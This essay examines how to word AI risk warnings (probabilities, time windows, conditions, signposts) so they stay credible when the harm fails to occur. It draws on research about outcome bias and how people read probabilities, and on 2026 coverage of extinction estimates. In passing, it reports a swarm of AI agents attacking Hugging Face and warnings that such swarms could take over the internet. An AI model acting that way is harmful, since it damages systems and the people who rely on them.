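# Wording AI Risk Warnings So That They Stay Credible When the Harm Does Not Occur

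## What an AI risk warning says, and what happens when the harm does not come

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence may cause some harm, meant to get people to act before the harm arrives. Such warnings are older than the AI industry. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Today many of the people who give these warnings study or build AI for a living. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

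Someone who warns of a 10% chance of disaster expects that it probably won't happen. When the date passes without a disaster, people look back at the warning and the person who gave it. A non-event is when the harm has not occurred by the time people judge the warning. A false alarm is a warning followed by a non-event, whether or not the warning was reasonable. The person who gave the warning risks losing credibility, which is how far an audience regards a speaker as trustworthy and expert.

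Critics already accuse people who warn about AI of raising false alarms. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) reviewed years of warnings about lost jobs, imminent dangers and loss of control, and concluded: "None of that has come to pass." To prepare for this criticism, authors can state a probability, set a time window within which the harm may occur, make the warning conditional on the capabilities AI systems have reached, or name in advance the observations that would change their minds.

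### The parts of a warning

Two posts from September 2026 show how much similar-sounding warnings can differ. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), agreed with Coxon and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) reported both posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

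Coxon and Hubinger both warned that everybody could die. Coxon gave a time window but no probability, while Hubinger gave both. Both men wrote "decade", but Coxon's window closes around 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036. Hubinger's figure is more than 10%, which could mean 11% or 90%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than". Maxwell dropped it and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.

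A conditional warning applies only if something else happens first. For AI, that condition is often a capability threshold, meaning a described and testable level of ability. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves, so his single figure combines two uncertainties. Suppose, for illustration, that such systems have a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone if they do. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the systems arrive, the figure should rise to about 20%, and if they never arrive, it should fall towards zero. A reader who sees only "10%" cannot separate the chance that the systems arrive from the danger they would pose if they did.

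Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a warning that gives a short time window but no probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) started from an incident that July in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm just as badly behaved but more capable "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because he described what a swarm could be able to do, he may have been right even if no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027. Only tests of what AI agents can do by then would settle whether he was right.

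In his long January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei went further, writing that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He was much more exact about the AI that concerned him, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought such systems might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

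A second kind of condition is what people do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected comparing AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Most warnings about AI therefore apply only if people don't act to prevent the harm, even when this condition is unstated. The people who give these warnings hope to help prevent the harm.

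The last part is the evidence, short of the harm itself, that would count for or against the warning, and authors most easily leave this part out. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, whose occurrence or absence would raise or lower confidence in the warning. Hubinger's post gives a reason for concern, which is that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but it gives readers nothing to check in, say, 2029.

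### Why sound warnings mostly come before nothing

In the fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" when he knows there is no wolf, and the villagers stop coming. The modern phrase has mostly lost the implication of lying, and people now accuse someone of crying wolf for being openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. But an honest shepherd would also raise many false alarms, and simple arithmetic shows why.

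Let *C* be the burden of taking a precaution, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *p* the probability that it occurs when nobody acts. The average loss from doing nothing is *p* × *L*. A precaution that reliably prevents the harm is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out to guard it, the shepherd should shout whenever the probability of a wolf is over 1%. He is right to shout at 2%, including the 98 times out of 100, on average, when there is no wolf.

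The threshold rises if the precaution is less effective. When guarding the flock removes only half the risk, the chance of a wolf must reach 2% before guarding is worthwhile. The threshold also depends on who has to act. The shepherd's neighbours may care only a tenth as much as he does about losing his sheep, which puts their threshold at 10%. He would then consider a 5% chance of a wolf worth a warning, but they would not consider it worth responding to. Similarly, a researcher who asks a company to delay a product may agree with the company on the probability of harm and still disagree about whether to act. *C* ought also to include the damage each false alarm does to the next warning, if people stop listening.

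A warning can also prevent the harm it describes by prompting people to take precautions. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and governments spent billions on the repairs. Little went wrong when the new year came, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. When no harm follows a warning, the harm may have been unlikely all along, it may have been a real risk that by luck did not occur, or someone may have prevented it. People cannot tell which from the absence of harm alone.

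### Outcome bias and calibration

A man leaves for the airport an hour early in case there is a crash on the motorway. The road is clear, he spends the extra hour waiting at the airport, and his family tells him he was silly to worry. They are showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision or forecast by how things turned out rather than by what people knew at the time. The road was clear by luck, and he could not have known it would be when he left.

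Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured the effect with medical cases. In one case, a doctor chose an operation for a man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of the doctor's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the decision and the risk were the same in both versions.

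Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The people who said outcomes should not count also rated it higher after success, at 1.71 against 0.96, though there were only 44 of them. Most participants thought the outcome should count, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce outcome bias by pointing it out.

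Surgeons are not forecasters, and other experiments test blame after a non-event directly. People also think less of a surgeon when the patient dies, so the bias would have to run in reverse for them to think less of someone who gives a warning when the harm does not occur.

However, losing trust after a false alarm can be reasonable rather than biased. Baron and Hershey accepted two cases in which an outcome is fair evidence about the quality of a decision. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad result is a clue that the reasoning was bad. Audiences are often in that position with AI researchers. The second case is a series of similar decisions. People who follow many forecasts learn something about the forecaster, just as they would learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing them repeatedly.

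Readers can use a series of forecasts to judge a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A single forecast cannot show calibration, and even a short series shows little. If ten unrelated warnings each have a true probability of 10%, the chance that none of the harms occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifty such warnings, the chance is about 0.5%, so fifty non-events would suggest that the stated probabilities were too high.

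Extinction is especially unsuited to this sort of scoring because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to keep the record. Warnings about AI also tend to be right or wrong together, since many of them depend on the same guess about how fast the technology will improve. Any useful record has to come from smaller and earlier forecasts by the person giving the warning.

### One warning in four wordings

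The following warning is invented. Its author means by "catastrophe" an event in which AI systems cause at least 10,000 deaths, and could publish it in any of these forms:

- "AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030."
- "AI could cause a catastrophe."
- "There is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030."
- "If AI systems become able to keep copies of themselves running on stolen computers for a month while security teams hunt for them, there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030. One confirmed case outside a laboratory would make me raise that figure. Two years at that level of ability without a case would make me lower it."

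Suppose 2030 ends and the harm has not occurred. The warning that said it "will" happen is then false. The author may have privately thought the chance was 10% and written "will" to get attention, but readers who hold the warning against the author are judging what the author wrote, not showing outcome bias.

A year without a catastrophe does not disprove a warning that AI "could" cause one. Reaching the end of 2040 without one would not disprove it either, and if a catastrophe did come, the author could claim to have foreseen it.

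When the harm does not occur, a warning that gave it a 10% chance is neither confirmed nor refuted. Estimates of 2% and 30% would also have meant that the harm probably would not occur, so one case is not enough to tell which estimate was right.

How people judge the conditional warning depends on what else they saw. If no AI system ever reached the stated ability, the 10% estimate never applied, and the absence of harm has no bearing on it. If testers found the ability in 2027 and security teams shut down two real cases in 2028, 2030 ending without the harm looks like a narrow escape from a real danger, and the author had promised to raise the figure after the first case. If the ability arrived in 2027 but no case had followed by 2029, the author should have published a lower figure, and readers can check whether that happened.

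In January 2031, therefore, neither "could" nor "10%" has been proved wrong, but "could" held up because it ruled nothing out. Readers can test a warning, preferably before the date arrives, by asking what would show that the author was mistaken. No event would show this for "could", whereas a long enough record of similar forecasts can show it for "10%", and the conditional version can also be checked against its signposts. If the 10% was a fair reading of the evidence when the author gave it, the warning held up because it was accurate. A single 10% forecast that nobody adds to a record is harder to tell apart from "could", although it still lets readers compare the risk with the cost of a precaution.

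A warning can be vague without being evasive. Amodei may not have had a number in January that he trusted, and people can still learn from an honest "could" which risks to watch. But such a warning does not become more credible just because time passes without proving it wrong.

The same test helps with Jones's complaint. For the claim that "unimaginable risks were imminent", he links to coverage of a 2023 warning by industry leaders that AI posed a risk of extinction. That warning gave no date, so three years without a catastrophe neither refute nor support it. Jones also objected that Coxon gave little detail about how humanity would die, and that there was no evidence of the self-improving AI that worries Hubinger. Amodei had written a month earlier that AI was already speeding up the building of its own successors. That disagreement is about evidence, so people can debate it now without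 waiting for 2036.

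## How the public reads a stated probability

Someone who reads that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody may forget the number, or remember it without knowing what it is 10% of. They may also understand it in 2026 and still treat it in 2036 as a failed prediction that everybody would die. That last mistake does the most damage to an author's credibility when the harm does not occur. Researchers have studied all three mistakes, though mostly with forecasts of rain and elections.

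### Thirty per cent of what?

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in autumn 2002. Participants imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and chose the best and worst of three explanations: that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, which about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose as the best explanation, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose "30% of the time" as the best explanation and the correct one as the worst.

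When they explained the forecast in their own words, most of these people correctly restated the percentage, for example as a 3 in 10 chance or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. But many did not know what it was a percentage of. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misreadings of stated probabilities to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a probability refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

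The reference class people assume affects how they can judge a forecast afterwards. Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day expects rain for certain, so a dry day seems to prove the forecaster wrong. Only the meteorologists' meaning allows for a dry day. The confusion made little difference before the event. People who chose the correct explanation would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". The equivalent mistakes about a 10% chance of extinction from AI would be to think that one in ten researchers expects extinction, or that AI will kill one person in ten.

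Later work is more encouraging. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 327 studies for the US weather service. In one of them, Juanchich and Sirota suspected that "days like tomorrow" was a clumsy way to word the right answer. When they offered "30% of simulations predict rain" instead, the vast majority of people chose it. Ripberger and colleagues also found that when a forecast gave a probability rather than simply stating what would happen, people nearly always made better decisions, trusted it more or understood it better.

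The journal version of the review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well. Mylne and Roberts (2024) came to the same conclusion in *"People don't understand probabilities" – or do they?*, a research review for the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. So the common belief that the public can't cope with probabilities is wrong, at least for weather. But people do need to be told what a percentage refers to.

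### Misread election forecasts

Election forecasts are closer to AI warnings than rain forecasts are, because each election happens only once and people care about the result. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) gave 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared their views. Participants read A's expected share of the vote, A's probability of winning, or both. The same polls can produce very different figures for the two measures, and in this race an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

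People who read that A had an 87% chance of winning put that chance at only 69.9% on average, partly because some people confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote. In the whole sample, 38% gave the same number for both. Nearly half of those people answered 50 to both questions, which may only mean that they had no idea. Among people who saw only the probability, 8.6% gave roughly that number as A's vote share.

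Although people understated the probability, they came away with an exaggerated idea of candidate A's lead. Those who read "87%" expected A to win 64.6% of the vote, while those who read the equivalent vote share expected 56.5%. Across all versions of the race, people who read a probability were also about 7 points more certain of the result, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The drift towards 50% also affected low probabilities, so readers might remember a 10% warning as higher. But at least some of the drift came from readers confusing the probability with a vote share, which an AI warning doesn't have.

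Westwood and colleagues then ran a game with 1,171 people, who started with $15. In each of five rounds they could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they won or lost $2 depending on the result. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the team's chance of winning was 20 points above even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 above. This time, with money at stake and the result shown straight away, all but 197 people repeated the probability correctly after every round.

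The gradual fall in voting suggests that people did not simply turn the probability into "we will win" or "we will lose", but the average could also fall gradually if they did. For example, one person might treat the result as certain and not vote once the forecast reaches 70%, while another does so at 90%.

### The wrong side of maybe

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and the New York Times gave her 85%, according to iMediaEthics. That left Donald Trump with chances of about 29% and 15%. After he won, pundits blamed pollsters and forecasters and announced "the death of data", the Harvard Gazette (2017) reported. Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, replied that the media had not understood probability.

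Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, called the pundits' mistake the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*. People who commit it treat any forecast above 50% as a yes and any below 50% as a no, and then mark it right or wrong. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, told Gardner and Tetlock that even sophisticated policy-makers did this. If he gave them a forecast of 80%, it took a great deal of insistence before they accepted that this left a one-in-five chance of the opposite.

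Prediction markets put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court overturning the Affordable Care Act, but the court upheld it. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that the markets had not been wrong, "just on the wrong side of maybe", and that an outcome can prove a forecast wrong only when the forecast is 0% or 100%.

That is strictly true, and the pundits were wrong to throw out every forecast, but Trump's victory was still evidence that some of the forecasts were bad. Some forecasters had given Clinton a 99% chance. His victory was nearly 29 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's figure as on theirs, which is good evidence that FiveThirtyEight had the better forecast. Westwood and colleagues explain that so many forecasters had put Clinton above 90% because they had not fully allowed for errors in the polls.

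An AI warning has the opposite problem. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" means only a little more than 10%, and we are all still here in 2036, the outcome he thought more likely will have happened. A reader who rounded 10% down to "no" would credit him with a correct forecast.

People can judge the same forecast differently depending on which outcome it names. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, told 112 people about a student who had predicted a football game between universities A and B, which B went on to win. Half read that the student had given A a 70% chance, and half read that the student had given B a 30% chance. The forecast was called wrong by 51.8% of people when it named A, but by only 21.4% when it named B. They seem to have paid more attention to whether the named team won than to the number. When Yeung repeated the experiment with 75 people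 in Beijing, the difference in how many called the forecast wrong was smaller and could have been due to chance, but people again rated the forecast that named the winner as more accurate.

In another of Yeung's experiments, which is closer to the case of a warning, participants judged a prediction about a proposal for student bus passes. When the proposal passed, the prediction that it had a "70% chance" of passing received an average accuracy rating of 5.97, while the prediction that it had a "30% chance" of failing received 3.79. When the proposal failed, participants rated the second prediction no higher, at 3.74. Someone who names an unlikely outcome may therefore get little credit whether or not it happens.

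AI warnings nearly always name the catastrophe. Yeung's results suggest that after a decade without one, "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" would look like a worse forecast than "a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone", although the two mean the same. The second wording would also be a weak warning. Yeung's participants had no stake in football or bus passes and were not deciding whether to trust the student again, so the difference in how people judge the two wordings could be larger or smaller for a real warning.

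### How severity changes the reading

People also take a phrase such as "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome. Ripberger and colleagues call this the severity effect, citing Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011), among others. They suggest, for example, that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% would probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%.

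Because no outcome is more severe than extinction, readers will probably take "a slight chance" of it to mean a higher probability than the author intended. When nothing happens, they will remember a stronger warning than the author gave. The evidence for this is not strong, though. Few studies have looked at how severity affects the way people read such phrases, and Ripberger and colleagues rate the validity of those studies as low, partly because so few are about weather, the subject of their review.

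The studies are also about phrases, which leave much more to interpret than a stated probability does. A reader who understands the number correctly may still be more frightened by a 10% chance of extinction than by a 10% chance of rain, because a bigger loss justifies acting at a smaller probability. Gardner gives the example of Russian roulette, where the chance of dying is only about 17% but nobody should find that reassuring.

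### How steady are people's own numbers?

Before September 2026, the research project AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest of four rounds, on how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or become "substantially disempowered". Participants gave a probability, read one of eleven arguments and gave a probability again. The mean answer was 24% and the median was 11%, so a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean.

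The answers depended on how people gave them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. Two of the buttons were labeled "<1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

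In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same probability after reading the argument, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their probabilities. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

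The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, possibly because it suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than many participants' own answers. A probability that a writer expects to alarm people may be lower than what some of them already believe.

This survey was quick and informal, and AI Impacts did not analyse it carefully. Its question had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction, so the 11% median is not the public's answer to Hubinger's question. The survey does suggest that many people have no settled probability in mind, and that the one they give can depend on whether they answer with a slider or a row of buttons.

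### What happened to "more than 10%"

In September 2026, a stated probability of extinction reached more people than any survey could. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's resignation post had been viewed over 110 million times. Hubinger clarified in his reply that the estimate was his own and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

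Here is how four writers restated Hubinger's estimate:

| | Chance | Time window | Whose estimate | Lack of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Next decade | His own | Included |
| Axios | Over 10% | Next decade | Hubinger's | Included |
| Ball | Greater than 10% | Next decade | Hubinger's | Left out |
| Jones | 10% | "The next, say, ten years" | Hubinger's | Left out |
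| Mueller | 10% | Next decade | "Some current discussion" | Left out |

The science writer Philip Ball discussed the warning in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in *Prospect* magazine, and the political scientist John Mueller discussed it in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). Ball, Jones and Mueller are all hostile to the warning, but all three kept its number and time window. Jones and Mueller dropped the words "more than", as Maxwell had. Mueller also did not say who made the forecast, so his readers in 2036 would not know whose forecast to check.

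Hubinger's post contained no explicit condition. The closest he came was his remark about the missing plan, which suggests that the risk would fall if somebody found one. Three of the four left that remark out. Axios also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and said most people "could" then die. Axios preserved the condition by quoting him directly, though he gave neither a number nor a date.

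Coxon's warning, which had no number, fared worse. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up his television interview with Anderson Cooper by reporting that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, said Coxon had told Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Readers of the two accounts would have come away with very different ideas of what Coxon thought.

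The title of Marcus's article, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), denies a flat prediction that Coxon's post had not made. Marcus was more careful in the article itself. He quoted Hubinger's post in full, and his main objection was that nobody had explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would manage to kill every human, which is a good reason to argue for a lower probability.

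CBS News headlines followed the same pattern. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) includes "could" but no chance or date. By late September, the headline was a yes-or-no question, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026). Gigerenzer and colleagues had heard of a similar case in Italy, where a meteorologist complained that journalists turned his percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

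These articles suggest that including a number helps people repeat a warning accurately. But there are only a handful of them, about two posts, and professional writers with the original in front of them are more likely to get it right than someone who hears about it from a friend. The articles also show only what the public was told, not what it understood.

Axios thought that people outside the AI companies were hearing the estimates as a safety alarm instead of "a probabilistic thought experiment". It compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A horrified passenger would have understood that number correctly. Hubinger believed the outcome he described could happen to everyone alive, so alarm is a reasonable response to his estimate if he is right.

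Axios was less careful about what the percentages referred to. It listed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's estimate of a risk of up to 20%, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things could go really badly without human extinction, and none of the three figures came with a date. A reader who compares them with Hubinger's will think that Amodei is the most worried of the four, when he may have been answering a broader question.

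Ball argued that journalists had assumed that the people who build AI must know best, and that the real dispute was over how the industry had framed the debate, not over the probabilities. Quoting the probabilities accurately would not answer this objection. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She had evidently understood the number, but Ball wanted somebody to ask where it came from.

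Mueller listed decades of failed predictions of doom, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. He wrote that today's alarmists are "more cagey" and that, if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to say they were "90 percent right".

The joke treats a probability as a mark out of 100. Forecasters mark predictions with scoring rules, most commonly the Brier score. For a single forecast, this is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a perfect score is 0. If nothing happens by 2036, a 10% forecast scores 0.1², or 0.01, and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. Both are excellent scores, so Mueller is right that a quiet decade would do the alarmists very little harm. But it would also be very weak evidence that they had been right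 to say 10%, so the joke would be a fair criticism of anyone who boasted about their score.

### From rain to extinction

People who can repeat a 30% chance of rain can presumably repeat a 10% risk from AI. It is less clear that they can use the AI figure as well, since nobody has any experience of a 10% chance of extinction. Ripberger and colleagues drew their most reassuring evidence largely from weather, where people find out the next day whether it rained, and they warn that readers are especially likely to misinterpret percentages for rare events. Westwood and colleagues make a similar point about elections, which are so infrequent that people have little to compare a 35% chance of winning with.

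Experience may matter less than it seems. In the rain study, people who had spent more of their lives with probability forecasts were only slightly more likely to understand them (a correlation of 0.2). Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended explaining plainly that a 30% chance of rain means that in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. An AI forecaster with a long enough record could write a similar sentence: "Of the things I have given a 10% chance, about one in ten has happened." There is no collection of similar planets in which to count extinctions, but this sentence only requires counting the forecaster's own predictions. A forecaster without a record can at least make clear that the number is a personal judgement, as Hubinger did.

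The tendency to judge a forecast by the outcome it names probably carries over best to AI warnings, because Yeung found it with one-off events that the participants knew nothing about. The severity effect should run in the same direction, but nobody can estimate its size for extinction from studies of milder harms. These findings also may not hold for people everywhere. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews of research on communicating risk, found that most of them were about health and that they leaned towards North America and Europe.

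Politics may make this worse. Ripberger and colleagues describe four studies in which people misread probabilities that conflicted with what they already believed, especially on divisive subjects such as gun control and climate change. People who were good with numbers seemed to misread them more. AI is becoming divisive too in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

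## Numbers or words: credibility after one forecast is judged

An author who thinks AI has about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe can write "a 10% chance" or "unlikely". The choice seems to matter little until people know what happened. After that, which wording makes them trust the author more depends on whether the catastrophe occurred. The researchers who recommended numbers for protecting credibility tested only unlikely events that happened, but an author who warns of a 10% chance should expect the catastrophe not to happen.

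### Which way a phrase points

When an event may or may not happen, the wording of a forecast can draw attention to either possibility. Psychologists call this directionality. Phrases such as "likely", "a small chance" and "a 10% chance of a catastrophe" have positive directionality, because they make people think about the event happening. "Doubtful" and "a catastrophe is unlikely" have negative directionality, because they make people think about it not happening. You might cook extra if a friend says there is some chance of coming to dinner, but you probably won't if the friend says it is doubtful, even though both phrases describe a low probability.

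Percentages mostly have positive directionality, but low ones can be ambiguous. Someone who hears that a stock has a 20% chance of soaring may take it as a reason to buy if most stocks have a much smaller chance.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), describe a task in which participants look at a chart of how far floodwater might spread, then fill in the distance in a sentence that begins "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend". They tend to write a distance beyond anything on the chart, as though the negative phrase "unlikely" meant 0%. They don't do this when the sentence contains a percentage instead. When it contains both, people still write such distances for "unlikely (20%)", but hardly ever for "20% (unlikely)".

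### When the unlikely event happens

If people hear "unlikely" as "it won't happen", they should feel misled when it does happen. To test this, Jenkins and colleagues had 291 people read about the eruption of a fictional volcano, after excluding nine others who failed an attention check. In the account, a volcanologist gave the chance that lava would flow 3.5 km in one of four ways: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

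Participants rated from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. Credibility was the average of the two ratings. Participants then read that the capital city was 3 km from the volcano and, a little later, that the lava had travelled more than 3.5 km. They then rated the expert again.

The expert lost credibility with all four wordings. The loss was greatest for "unlikely" and smallest for "20% likelihood". The expert who said "unlikely" with the number in brackets after it still lost significantly more credibility than the one who gave only the number. Participants also rated the prediction as more correct when it was worded "20% likelihood (unlikely)" than when it was worded "unlikely" alone. A second sample of 300 people gave similar ratings.

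The expert in the story had not made a mistake, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Jenkins and colleagues put the word "erroneous" in inverted commas throughout for that reason. Their participants still found the expert less credible afterwards. The wording accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much credibility the expert lost, so giving a number reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

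The wording made no reliable difference to credibility before the lava arrived. It also did not affect whether participants would evacuate the city, either before the eruption's outcome was clear or when they imagined the same forecast two years later. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, but the city was imaginary and they did not actually have to leave.

Jenkins and colleagues think directionality is the best explanation. "Unlikely" had made people think about the lava stopping short, so its arrival contradicted what they had in mind, whereas "20%" had not focused them on that outcome. They also mention the possibility that numbers make people reason more carefully in general.

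### Ranges

Many authors prefer a range to a single figure, because "10%" can suggest that somebody measured something. Jenkins and colleagues expected ranges to do better after an unlucky outcome for this reason. In their second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire that spread further than an expert had thought likely. The expert had said "unlikely", "20% likelihood" or "10–30% likelihood". "Unlikely" did worst again, but the range did no better than the single figure.

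The third experiment, with 246 people, compared a forecast of "20%" with ranges of 10–30% and 15–25%. The expert who gave the narrower range seemed to lose slightly less credibility, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants who were worse with numbers lost more trust in the expert, especially in the fire scenario. With about 80 people per format, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between formats.

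There is some evidence that giving a range helps forecasters stay credible. Jenkins and colleagues cite work by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) on forecasts of a terrorist attack. When the outcome was the opposite of what the forecast had suggested, people blamed the forecaster less and found them more credible if they had given a range rather than a single percentage.

So an author who believes the risk is between 5% and 15% can say so without much fear of looking incompetent later. These experiments don't cover Hubinger's "more than 10%", which has no upper limit. Participants who read "10–30%" knew that the expert thought the event would probably not happen, but Hubinger's readers could not know that from his figure.

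### When the unlikely event does not happen

Jenkins and colleagues concluded that scientists should use numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. But for unlikely events, they had studied only cases where the event occurred. Their results could mean that people prefer numbers whatever the outcome, or that "unlikely" did badly because it suggested the event would not occur. Telling these explanations apart required testing what people think when the unlikely event does not occur.

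Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, did this with a stock tip. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser where to invest. The adviser described the chance that one company's stock would rise substantially over the next year as "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a percentage (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). Participants imagined following the forecast, buying the stock if its chances were high and not buying it if they were low. They then learned whether the stock had gone up or down, and whether they were richer or poorer as a result.

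This time, credibility combined three ratings that participants made after the outcome: how accurate the forecast had been, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. The table gives each difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Forecast | Outcome | Wording that left the adviser more credible |
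|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Stock rose | The number (*d* = 0.96, then 0.80) |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Stock fell | The word (*d* = 0.80, then 0.46) |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Stock rose | No reliable difference |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Stock fell | No reliable difference |

The first row agrees with the volcano study. The second shows the opposite, which rules out a general preference for numbers. In the first experiment, the outcome strongly affected how people rated the adviser, except when the adviser had given a low number. People blamed that adviser less when the stock rose, but also gave the adviser less credit when it fell.

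If a warning gives a 10% chance of harm from AI and the harm does not occur, the case belongs in the second row, where "unlikely" did better than a number. Numbers protected the adviser's credibility only in the first row, where the unlikely event occurred.

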